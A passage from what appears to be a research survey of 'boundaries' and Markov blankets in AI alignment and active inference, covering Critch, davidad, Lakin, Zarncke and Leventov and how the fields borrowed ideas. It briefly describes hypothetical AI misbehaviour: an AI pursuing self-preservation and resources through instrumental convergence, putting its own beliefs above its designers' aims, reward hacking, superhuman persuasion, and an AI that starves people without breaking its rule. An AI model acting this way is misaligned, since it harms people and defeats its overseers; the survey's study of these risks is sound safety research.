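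In the same dialogue, Lakin raises the difficulty that other agents are sovereign, from an observer's point of view, only as long as the observer lacks information about their internal states. Anyone with a detailed brain scan and the means to simulate it would have a model that let them see through the boundary. This is troubling because a superintelligent AI is the observer most likely to have such a model. Davidad suggests using boundaries to identify the humans and then defining a cooperative game in which they count as players, even if the AI's model makes them look more like scripted characters. He says he has not thought about this idea much.

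Davidad's earlier proposal from 2022, which Lakin quotes in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), was a "night watchman", an AI more powerful than any rival that guarantees its citizens basic security and does nothing else. Its utility would be the minimum, over all citizens, of how far their boundaries are violated. Suppose we score violations as negative numbers, and one policy gives three citizens 0, 0 and −5 while another gives each of them −2. The night watchman would choose the second policy because its worst-off citizen does better, even though the total violation is greater, 6 against 5.

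An AI tasked with minimising boundary violations would mildly violate two people's boundaries to spare a third something worse, whereas an AI that treats boundaries as a constraint would refuse. The two approaches conflict whenever protecting one person requires intruding on another. Lakin disagreed with tasking an AI to minimise violations.

### Applying the rule to cases

Whether infiltration occurs depends on what counts as the passive boundary. If the boundary is the outer layer of the body in full physical detail, almost nothing infiltrates. A bullet has to pass through the skin, so for an instant the state of the skin includes the bullet. Over short enough time steps, that state predicts the damage as well as anything outside does. Any square on a grid had a perfect boundary for the same reason.

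In his answers to a list of hard cases under Lakin's post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), Davidad says that boundaries divide up an abstract model of the world, not physical space. In this model, influence reaches a person through the usual flow of sensory information. An action pierces the boundary if it makes the model predict worse than the best model that has the same variables but also allows influences to cross the boundary.

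The table takes the passive boundary to be what a person's senses register.

| Case | Infiltration | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting someone | yes | yes |
| Destroying someone's food supply | no | yes |
| Catching a virus from the air | yes | usually |
| Absorbing vitamins from bread | yes | no |
| Reading someone's mind with a scanner | no, but exfiltration | often |
| Persuading someone by speech | no | sometimes |
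| Surgery with consent | yes | rarely |
| Two people coming to share their interests | no | rarely |

The rule fits shooting better than it fits less direct ways of killing. Davidad thinks that destroying a person's food almost surely doesn't pierce their boundary, which is why he wants the separate goals. Walling someone up in their own house probably does, because a model that assumes people can walk between nearby streets, as they normally can, will now predict badly. Withholding a cure definitely does not, in his view, because an omission has no counterfactual impact.

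A comment on Lakin's compilation describes an AI that runs the whole economy until people can no longer support themselves, then stops and watches them die, all without violating any boundary. One reply is that stopping would break an agreement, which is a kind of theft, but this works only if the AI had made an agreement.

Lakin lists airborne viruses among the leaks in human boundaries, and they do get past the senses, but so do vitamins. The problem is worse for a single cell, because viruses generally don't break through its membrane. The cell lets them in, much as it lets in nutrients. The commenter who raised this could not say how infection differs from feeding without referring to preferences, which the membrane idea was supposed to avoid.

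A scanner that reads thoughts causes exfiltration, an outward flow of influence, which Lakin's definition does not count as a violation. He suggests tracking exfiltration as well to protect privacy, but says he needs to think more about it. Counting all exfiltration as a violation would be too broad, since, as he points out, brain waves constantly spread into the surroundings.

Persuasion uses the senses as they normally work, and Davidad calls it a weak point of the concept. He thinks that showing someone an advertisement may pierce the boundary if its effect goes beyond ordinary human influence. His criterion can detect this, while a measure of infiltration cannot. For example, suppose the abstract model gives a 10% chance that a person will buy something after seeing an advertisement, and a new kind of advertisement raises the actual chance to 90%. Everything passes through the person's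 eyes, so infiltration is zero, but the model's prediction error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about 2.5 bits.

However, the error measures how unusual the influence is, and an unusually good teacher would also make people behave in ways the model did not predict. Davidad wants further criteria for psychological harm. One would forbid superhuman systems from communicating with people, and human-level AIs would reject any action that anyone could read as a message. A commenter doubts that this ban is achievable when countries and advertisers already profit from AI that influences people. Another criterion is a test for deception, which requires modelling mental states as beliefs.

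Two people usually come to share their interests by talking and living together, which involves neither infiltration nor harm. But another commenter argues that a friendship or family acts as a being with its own membrane. If so, killing one friend damages something that includes the other, although nobody has touched the survivor's blanket. And if an AI treats a couple as one system, anything one partner does to the other happens inside the blanket, so the rule doesn't cover it, just as it doesn't cover cancer.

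### Crossing and violating

Piercing a boundary can be right, as in consensual surgery. Davidad points out that without "boundary protocols", an overzealous protector could prevent a surgeon from cutting out a tumour that the patient wants removed. He credits the idea to Critch and thinks it would be better than his own version, but he doesn't see how to work out the mathematics.

Critch's example in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* involves two single-celled organisms, paramecia named Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its boundary to exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. Overriding the rule would be a violation. Critch speculates that colonies of living systems tend to develop standard protocols for respecting boundaries, because observers can agree more easily on whether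 a boundary has been respected than on most preferences. He thinks there may be a theorem here. His human example is the Belmont Report, an American code of research ethics that requires scientists to respect their subjects' autonomy.

Critch's decision-rule criterion handles surgery fairly well, since the patient's own decision led to the operation. It handles infection and fraud less well, because the cell's decision rule operated normally when it let the virus in, and so did the victim's when a con artist talked her out of her savings. Critch could answer that a rule has to keep fitting over time, and the virus soon makes the cell's old rule false. But a general anaesthetic also suspends the patient's usual decision rule for hours, so we would have to ask whether the patient agreed to that beforehand. The criterion then depends heavily on consent, which is hard to describe without mentioning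 what people want.

### Objections to membranes as a safety rule

Lakin accepts that all real boundaries leak and that the true blanket between a person and the world includes the arrows he left out. He replies that people try to minimise the leakage, so an AI could respect the blanket they are trying to have. A graded measure would also help, such as infiltration in bits or the density in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*. But a threshold in bits would not separate harmful infiltration from harmless infiltration. A bullet fired with a probability of one half infiltrates one bit, while an unfelt magnetic field that leaves one of sixteen equally likely, harmless traces in the body infiltrates four.

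An attack through the proper channel, such as the senses, does not count as infiltration. A commenter on Lakin's distillation writes that it helps little to know that someone can hijack you only through your senses and not by some overlooked route. The commenter adds that a mind can even hijack itself by modelling a malicious thing in such detail that the model starts to act on its own. The commenter's practical solution is to live inside a sealed computation that receives no input until one is ready for it.

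Lakin largely agreed and hoped later work on membranes would deal with the problem. Another defender wants AI systems that leave people's membranes alone, and also technology that makes those membranes stronger. This reply is better suited to scams and viruses than to a superintelligent persuader because, as the first commenter says, humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses.

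A person can be harmed without anything crossing their membrane. One commenter imagines an enemy who creates minds that a man called Steve would care about and hurts them without ever telling him, so nothing inside Steve's membrane changes. Patching the loopholes people can find would not protect Steve from an AI that wants to hurt him and can find others. The commenter concludes that the effort should go into making sure the AI does not want to hurt him.

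Many Markov blankets belong to things nobody values, such as tumour cells and patches of empty air. One proposal is to agree on a minimal membrane for each being that matters morally. Another is to give every possible membrane some weight, with most of the weight on individual humans. Someone asked why the AI's designers shouldn't just write humans into the rule. The answer was that they could do so as a backstop, but that this leaves out dogs and anyone the designers forget.

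Either way, the moral judgement comes from outside the mathematics. The proponent of weights also conjectured that any rule about the state of the membrane alone would probably be too weak to prevent damage or so strict that it frustrated the being inside.

**Perhaps people draw boundaries instead of finding them.** A commenter suggests accepting this and defining boundaries to match human values. Lakin replied that he does not think boundaries are subjective, at least not straightforwardly. Miyazono, another participant, raised hard cases under the dialogue with davidad that support the commenter's view. It is unclear when a fetus gets a boundary of its own, whether euthanasia is always a violation, and how much carbon dioxide breathed on someone, or alcohol served to them, would count as one.

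Miyazono sees an advantage in admitting that people choose some of these boundaries, since designers could then build systems to match the ones the law already protects. Such a system would be useful, but it would be enforcing the law and would inherit any mistakes in it.

### Finding agents by intervention

Even with an agreed rule, an AI would still have to find the blankets. Lakin suggested causal discovery, which infers from data or experiments which variables cause which, and pointed to *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022). He recalls asking a member of the research group whether the method could find agents in the real world and getting a tentative yes, though this did not seem to be the group's goal.

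Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would act differently if its actions had different consequences. In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It ends up on the square it chose 75% of the time and on the other square otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this goes left.

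The method treats the slipperiness, the placing of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule as variables, which it calls mechanisms, and proceeds in three steps:

1. It varies one variable while holding all the others fixed, to see which variables respond directly to which.
2. For each mechanism that responds to another, it checks whether the response is for the sake of a goal. The mouse stops caring about slipperiness if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is only a means. It still responds to the placing of the cheese, but stops if its own choice no longer affects anything.
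3. It labels the variables that respond in this way as decisions and the things they respond to for their own sake as goals, and groups connected decisions and goals into one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this recovers the correct picture under five assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like. Real people do not always choose optimally, and experimenters could not control variables that freely when studying them.

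The method finds decisions and goals, but it does not sort variables into an inside and an outside, as finding a blanket would. The modeller has to supply the variables, including the mouse's choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the same mouse counts as an agent or not depending on whether the modeller draws the mechanisms as separate variables, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer, although agency seems to come in degrees.

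The agents identified by this definition also don't match the beings that need protection. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, but a thermostat together with its designers is. A newborn baby or a patient under anaesthetic would not adapt to new consequences, but nobody thinks that an AI may therefore ignore their boundaries. Carrying out the second step on a real person would itself violate their boundaries by cutting their choices off from all their effects, though Kenton and colleagues note that thought experiments and simulations can replace physical experiments.

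### Finding agents in recorded data

Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tries to find agents without intervening and without labels for which variables belong to which agent. He wants to detect powerful agents that people might overlook because they have no obvious body, which is almost the reverse of Lakin's concern.

His program starts with a table of variables recorded over time. It drops variables that hardly change and groups the rest into clusters that share a lot of mutual information. It then tests whether each cluster has a blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage, ε, because he thinks no real boundary is exact. If the tests fail, it tries again with fewer clusters. Finally, it sorts each cluster's variables into sensory, active and internal ones and treats everything else as external. To handle moving agents, he proposes using quantities that stay the same as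 the agent moves.

Zarncke takes the four-way division from *The Markov blankets of life*, a paper that Friston co-wrote, so here the borrowing is explicit. The condition he tests is

$$P(I_{t+1},E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)=P(I_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)\;P(E_{t+1}\mid I_t,S_t,A_t)$$

where $I$, $S$, $A$ and $E$ are the internal, sensory, active and external variables. In words, someone who knows the present state of the agent learns nothing about its next internal state from the next state of the environment. This is neither Friston's steady-state blanket nor Critch's measure, and it can disagree with Critch's in both directions. In the earlier coin example with a 10% leak, infiltration is above zero, but Zarncke's condition holds exactly, because the next toss is independent of the one that leaked in. In the example where a single toss sets both the inside and the outside, infiltration is zero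 and Zarncke's condition fails.

He tested the program on simulated agents, simple controllers in a shared environment, and reports that it soon merges agents that share resources or otherwise interact. He also found that it puts variables that rarely change in the wrong group unless it has a great deal of data, and that it counts agents that do exactly the same thing as one agent, such as solar panels in different places that all respond to the same sunlight. Merging agents that interact would be a serious fault in a system meant to protect individuals, since people share resources and interact all the time. An AI that treated a household as one agent would not detect violence within it.

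Zarncke also sketches an extension of the method, which he has not implemented. An internal variable would count as memory if its past values help predict the agent's next internal state. If one agent's memory predicts another agent's actions, the first agent has some model of the second.

He says the method does not yet discover agents in real-world data. The computation grows very quickly with the number of variables, and a missed common cause can put boundaries in the wrong places. The method also needs detailed data about the agent's internals, and he says "for sure we can't look into humans". He finds some consolation in people possibly having access to the internals of powerful AI systems. The method might therefore work better for finding an AI than for finding the people the AI should respect.

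*Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft, proposes a way to choose the scale at which to look for blankets. It argues that in systems under selection pressure, blankets form at the scale where causes determine their effects most strongly. If that held for organisms, it would help explain why a person is a more natural unit than half a cell. But it would still pick out tumours, which are also under selection.

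### Which commitments survive

The proposal keeps two of Friston's five commitments largely intact. The blanket still belongs to a dynamical system, since Lakin, Critch and Zarncke all describe states that change over time. It is also supposed to be a real boundary, and the proposal depends on this more than Friston's theory does, because an AI and the people it deals with must agree on where the boundary is. Davidad's version is less firm on this second point, because he places the boundary in an abstraction of the world that people help to build.

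Critch's and Zarncke's diagrams divide the blanket into sensory and active parts, but Lakin's does not. The example of the forced finger on the trigger is a good reason to keep the division. None of these writers claims that the inside must infer the outside. Zarncke would look for memory and models of other agents in the data, and might not find any.

Lakin claims that agents try to minimise infiltration rather than free energy. The two quantities can vary independently. Shocking news causes a lot of surprise but no infiltration, while a symptomless virus that most people carry causes infiltration but little surprise. Lakin presents his claim as an observation about living things and does not derive it from the Markov blanket.

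Neither Pearl's nor Friston's account includes a second party with a duty towards the blanket. Pearl's blanket identifies the variables a program can ignore, and Friston's separates a cell from the fluid around it. Lakin and davidad add an AI that can act on both sides of the boundary, a rule about which of its actions are permissible, and a choice of whose boundaries count. The paramecia and surgeon examples add consent, which would let whoever is inside the boundary change what the rule permits.

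## How far alignment and active inference researchers used each other's work

Researchers in both fields write about Markov blankets, but that is weak evidence that they used each other's work. This section distinguishes four degrees of contact. In a mention, a writer names the other field's work, but the argument does not depend on it. In an answered objection, someone criticises an idea from the other field and someone else replies. If nobody replies, the criticism counts only as a mention, however careful it is. In a takeover, a writer uses a definition or method from the other field and could not make the argument without it. A joint result is a theorem, method or experiment that people from both fields produce together.

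### Alignment writing that kept Friston's meaning

Leventov describes himself as an independent researcher, blogger and philosopher with a special interest in active inference. He tried early on to bring Friston's concept of an agent into alignment research. In *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* (2022), he wrote that active inference seemed highly relevant to alignment but that people on LessWrong seldom mentioned it.

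Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources. An active inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy. Expected free energy is low if the plan will probably lead to observations the agent prefers, such as a body temperature of about 37 °C, and if the agent expects to learn from it. The theory sets no limit on how far ahead the agent looks. Expected free energy summed over an indefinite future diverges, but the agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans better. Leventov identifies this with instrumental convergence, since it gives an agent a reason to become more capable whatever its preferences are.

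Leventov therefore warned that an AI of this kind might believe that it is a free energy minimiser and sometimes put that belief ahead of whatever its designers tried to instil. He said a sufficiently intelligent one could pick up the belief by reading the literature. He also proposed including humans in the AI's Markov blanket, so that it perceives the world only by talking to people. He compared this to an oracle AI, which only answers questions, but said he had not reviewed the work on oracles and did not know whether active inference added anything to it.

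This is Friston's blanket, with people as the sensory and active states, so the AI could affect a power grid, for example, only through someone who worked there. It reverses Lakin's arrangement, in which each person has a blanket and the AI is outside it. But the blanket would not protect the people in it, because internal states act directly on active states in Friston's equations, and so the AI could act directly on those people. An operator who carried out every instruction from the AI without question would still fully meet the conditions for a blanket.

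The post adopted Friston's theory, but the only exchange under it was about notation. A reader working through the 2022 textbook *Active Inference* asked whether a probability in the theory belonged to the agent's model or to the world. The answer was that it belonged to the agent, that the book explains this poorly, and that a paper written to clear up the confusion had only added to it.

A commenter on Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* used Friston's theory to answer Eisenstat's objection that no fixed set of regions can follow a grasshopper that hops unpredictably. Drawing on a version of the free energy principle for quantum systems, the commenter argued that properties should not be assigned to small regions of spacetime, because physics studies objects and position is one of their properties. On this view, the best model of a grasshopper would have variables for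 its age, hunger and temperature, and for its distance from shade and attractive smells. A hop changes the values of these variables but not the boundary. The commenter admitted that such boundaries are approximate, because no system is perfectly separable from its surroundings.

Someone then asked how an AI system would locate these properties, and nobody in the thread offered a method. Demski had already raised this difficulty for any model that includes the agent from the start, and it remains when restated in quantum terms.

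*understanding agency through markov blankets*, written in the alignment training programme MATS, keeps Friston's picture but leaves out the mathematics, which the author thought made the ideas less clear. In this picture, a goal is a strong expectation about one's own experience that comes true only if one acts. Expecting to be well fed is a goal, but expecting to get hungry without food is not. Someone who expects to be successful might apply to a prestigious university, or might avoid the risk of rejection by deciding that its courses are not that interesting. The second response protects the expectation without achieving anything. The author compares it to reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers intended.

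The comparison is useful, but the blanket contributes little to it, because any theory in which an agent knows the world only through its senses would allow the same self-deception. The post therefore adopts active inference's account of goals but does little more than mention the blanket. A commenter was glad that someone in alignment was paying attention to blankets, but disputed the author's remark that a rock's boundary is more robust than a living being's. A hammer blow destroys a rock's blanket, whereas an injured person preserves their blanket by acting to keep their internal states within bounds.

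*An informal definition of goals for embedded agents*, from the same MATS group, divides the world into the agent, the external world, and the observations and actions between them. It defines a goal in nearly the same way, as an event that is likely, but only if the agent acts to bring it about. The paper does not use the word "blanket", so a search for that term would miss it.

The program for finding agents in recorded data is a clearer case, since Zarncke took its four kinds of variable from a paper that Friston co-wrote. But in the main text of his post, Zarncke credits "johnswentworth, and others" with the idea of modelling an agent by its boundary, which Friston had published in 2013. A reader who followed only that credit would miss Friston's work.

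*A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (2025) applies Friston's theory to AI safety. It proposes an AI system made of many agents that keep their beliefs separate from their preferences, both in natural language that people can read. Safety constraints pass between levels through nested Markov blankets. Engineers create these blankets by deciding which module receives messages from which, so nobody has to discover them. This avoids most of the objections to blankets in nature, but the blankets then depend on the quality of the engineering. The proposed research programme centres on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles. Solving them would show that such a system can reason, but not that the constraints hold when it has a reason to evade them.

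### What happened in the comment threads

In the comments on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, the reader who pointed Critch to Friston's 2013 paper evidently knew both literatures and had recently talked about Friston's division of the blanket at an online seminar on abstraction. They found Friston's papers interesting but verbose and short of definitions. They thought Critch had already gone much further and hoped that Critch's post would clear up the confusion. They had also heard that the 2013 paper contained serious errors, which fits what Biehl and colleagues showed about its central lemma. Another reader invited people to join a study group, by then in its fifth cohort, on the 2022 textbook.

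Critch's published comparison with active inference cites a 2009 paper by Friston and the 2022 textbook, but not the 2013 paper that introduced Markov blankets to the field. His three criticisms of free energy minimisation are serious work, but they count only as a mention of the field unless an active inference researcher replies to them.

Friston's style may explain part of this. Critch found his writings hard to follow, and the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit said in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) that the presentation of many of the original papers was "sort of horrible". Kulveit recommended the same textbook that Critch had come across. Friston seems to agree that his writing is unclear, since he jokes in the book's preface that his co-authors did not let him write much of it because it needed a clear style.

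The most direct technical exchange took place in the comments on Demski's post. A commenter wrote that blankets can move and can allow an object to exchange matter with its environment. The commenter added that every node has a blanket, so blankets alone do not define objects, and that an object is defined by the statistics of its blanket. These are Beck and Ramstead's main claims.

The reply concerned a side remark that the intersection of several nodes' blankets is also a blanket. This claim is false, and Beck and Ramstead make it too. The reply's counterexample was a three-by-three grid of nodes, where the blankets of the two top corners share only the node between them, which is not a blanket for either corner.

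The reply was correct, but the commenter's main point did not depend on the remark. A blanket's membership can change, as Beck and Ramstead later illustrated with the example of a flame. Demski withdrew his conclusion because of Wentworth's argument about general random variables, so the correction came from within alignment research.

The commenter probably knew Beck and Ramstead's work well. Like that work, the comment appeals to systems identification (the engineering practice of characterising a system by its inputs and outputs), uses the idea that a blanket's statistics define an object, and makes the same mistake about intersections. The shared mistake is good evidence of a connection, because people can reach the same truth separately more easily than the same mistake. These similarities don't establish who the commenter was.

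### What each side cites

The 49 references in Beck and Ramstead's paper include nothing by Critch, Demski or Wentworth, although there was reason to expect influence from alignment. Beck had attended a workshop with Critch and Demski about a year earlier, and the paper addresses objects that move, which was Demski's subject.

The paper has a section replying to critics. For the objection that blankets cannot fit flames or organisms, whose material keeps changing, it cites Raja and colleagues' 2021 paper, a 2022 paper by the philosophers Ezequiel Di Paolo and Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Randall Beer, and a 2025 book by the philosopher Kathryn Nave. Eisenstat's grasshopper example is closely related to this objection. But Raja and colleagues published two years before Demski's post, so Beck and Ramstead did not need to learn of the problem from alignment researchers.

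Friston's supporters do answer critics who publish in academic venues. Beck and Ramstead's reference list includes two comments on Aguilera and colleagues' paper about weakly coupled systems, both from the same year as the paper. The alignment criticisms appeared mainly as forum posts, and the list contains preprints, a thesis and a book but no forum posts. Beck and Ramstead may therefore have known the alignment arguments but not considered them citable. One reference list is also weak evidence about a whole field, even where citations between the two fields seemed likely.

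Alignment researchers cite active inference work more often than the reverse, but they discuss it only briefly. Demski cites Bruineberg and colleagues and calls their critique competent. Zarncke cites the 2018 paper and also mentions *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*. *Markov Blanket Density* is mainly about perception and action in space, and argues that classic active inference treats the environment as empty and passive. In December 2025, Zarncke wrote that he knew of no implementation that used blankets to find agents. Beck and Ramstead had published their algorithm more than nine months earlier. It finds objects rather than agents, but it addresses a problem Zarncke lists as open, which is that a fixed set of variables cannot follow something that moves.

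Both sides lost something by this. Zarncke's program counted several solar panels that respond identically to sunlight as one agent. Beck and Ramstead distinguish an object from its type, and they define two ways for objects to share a type:

- Two objects are **weakly equivalent** if their blankets have the same steady-state statistics or reward rate.
- Two objects are **strongly equivalent** if the histories of their blankets have the same statistics.

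For example, suppose a heater's blanket consists only of its on/off state. One heater switches every minute and another every two minutes. Both are on half the time, so they are weakly equivalent, but they aren't strongly equivalent because they switch at different intervals. Zarncke's solar panels would be several objects of one type.

The same definition bears on a question that Critch had left open. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses for every copy of its algorithm, and Critch asked how two algorithms could recognise that they compute the same function. Strong equivalence does not answer this because, as Beck and Ramstead point out, a blanket's statistics depend on the environment as well as the object. Two copies of a chess program, one playing a beginner and the other a grandmaster, would have blankets with different histories but the same policy, which Beck and Ramstead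 can derive if the blanket splits into sensory and active parts. Neither Critch nor Beck and Ramstead make this connection.

### The 2024 workshops

Researchers from the two fields met at workshops on boundaries. Lakin (2023), in *Apply to the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop for AI Safety*, asked for people with experience of active inference, among other fields, and later listed thirteen participants in the February 2024 event. Critch, Demski, Garrabrant and davidad came from alignment. Beck came from active inference, as did Manuel Baltieri, the corresponding author of Bruineberg, Dolega, Dewhurst and Baltieri's critique of Friston blankets. Two other participants, Adam Goldstein and Alex Zhu, also took part in a Topos Institute workshop on active inference and category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate. Biehl, who led the technical critique of Friston, spoke at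 a second, more mathematical boundaries workshop that year. The discussions and write-ups there dealt with control theory, gliders as closed dynamical systems, and the law of requisite variety, which says that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Blankets were not a main topic. Contact continued after the workshops, as Lakin reports spending $3,000 left over from the workshop grant on Baltieri's travel from Japan to the ILIAD conference. A working group described in Foresight Institute's *Formalizing Boundaries Empirically @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* did discuss blankets as one of two approaches to identifying boundaries, but this does not show that the group produced a result using them. Two of the three main guests from the blanket literature were critics of Friston's use of the idea, which may be one reason the workshops did not spread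 it.

The table grades the main contacts, with a dash where there was none.

| Work or exchange | Direction | Degree of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Critch's comparison with Friston | alignment to active inference | mention |
| Leventov's post on instrumental convergence | active inference to alignment | takeover |
| Quantum defence under Lakin's post | active inference to alignment | answered objection |
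| *understanding agency through markov blankets* | active inference to alignment | takeover of goals, mention of blankets |
| Zarncke's program | active inference to alignment | takeover |
| *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* | active inference to AI safety | takeover |
| Dynamic blankets under Demski's post | active inference to alignment | answered objection |
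| Beck and Ramstead's references | alignment to active inference | – |
| 2024 workshops | both | meeting, with no joint result on blankets |

In every case of borrowing in the table, alignment or safety researchers took ideas from active inference. Critch's comparison is the only item in which an alignment researcher made an argument about Friston's theory, and it received no reply.

### Borrowing, a common source or convergence

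Alignment researchers could have borrowed the idea of blankets around agents from Friston, taken blankets from Pearl as Friston had done, or reached the same idea independently because they were working on the same problem. These explanations should leave different traces. If they borrowed from Friston, they would probably have kept some feature that Pearl's work lacks and the problem does not require, such as Friston's names for the four sets, the steady state, or one of his mistakes. If they started from Pearl, they would have used graphs and conditional independence but might have added quite different things from Friston. If they reached the idea independently, researchers who had read neither Friston nor Pearl would have arrived at the same features.

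Zarncke and Leventov say they borrowed ideas from active inference, and the MATS post on blankets also cites it as a source. Wentworth's nested blankets come from causal models and do not depend on Friston's work.

It is hard to tell whether Critch's definition draws on active inference. He says that he built it from scratch on Pearl's approach to causality, and he mentions having seen Wentworth present the Markov blanket at several AI safety meetings, so he could have learned the term without Friston. Most later work on boundaries builds on Critch's. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad attributes the mathematical details to Critch, and the forum page Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* uses Critch's definition and doesn't mention Friston.

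But Pearl's blanket has no active and passive parts, so the division cannot have come from Pearl. If working on the problem were enough to produce it, other alignment researchers should have reached it too. Garrabrant thought of boundaries as symmetric until he read Critch's post, Wentworth's theory has no such division, and Lakin left it out of his diagram for simplicity. These are only a few people, who also read one another, but their work suggests that researchers are less likely to reach the division independently than the similarity of the two diagrams implies.

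Critch had read some Friston, which could have helped. From the 2009 paper he cites, he could have learned to see perception and action as two halves of one process, but not to divide a Markov blanket between them, because Friston's blanket came four years later. Critch explains the resemblance to the 2022 textbook by writing that Friston has inspired so many people that "it makes sense people are converging somewhat". This mixture of borrowing and convergence is probably the best explanation available.

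Reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, is another possible common source besides Friston and Pearl. Its agents receive observations and return actions, so anyone who drew a Markov blanket around one would probably divide the boundary into inputs and outputs. Beck and Ramstead make this link explicit when they recover a policy from the two parts. Critch may have combined the blanket with this division from his general knowledge of decision theory and machine learning, without drawing on Friston.

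Critch's dated drafts and reading notes could settle some of this. If his first draft already contained the division, that would rule out the textbook as its source, since he found the book after finishing his second draft, but it would not rule out the 2009 paper. Critch's definition also avoids Friston's mistakes, such as inferring that inside and outside are independent at a single moment because neither directly influences the other. This is weaker evidence against borrowing, because a careful borrower would have corrected those mistakes.

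The case that the two fields reached the same problem independently is strongest for moving agents. Raja and colleagues had argued by 2021 that Markov blankets fit badly with things that exchange their matter, and Eisenstat's argument, which used a grasshopper as its example, reached LessWrong in 2023. The first argument is about matter passing through a boundary and the second is about a path that nobody can predict, a difference one would expect if they had found the problem separately. However, Demski had read at least one critic of Friston, so it would still be worth asking Eisenstat what he had read.

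A more general test, which would be easy to run, is to ask students who know Bayesian networks, but have read neither Friston nor Critch, to define the boundary of an agent in a network that runs through time. If most of them divided it into sensory and active parts, the resemblance between Critch's diagram and Friston's would need no further explanation. If hardly any did, borrowing would become much more likely. The researcher would also have to record the students' background in reinforcement learning, which might affect their answers more than anything they had read about blankets.
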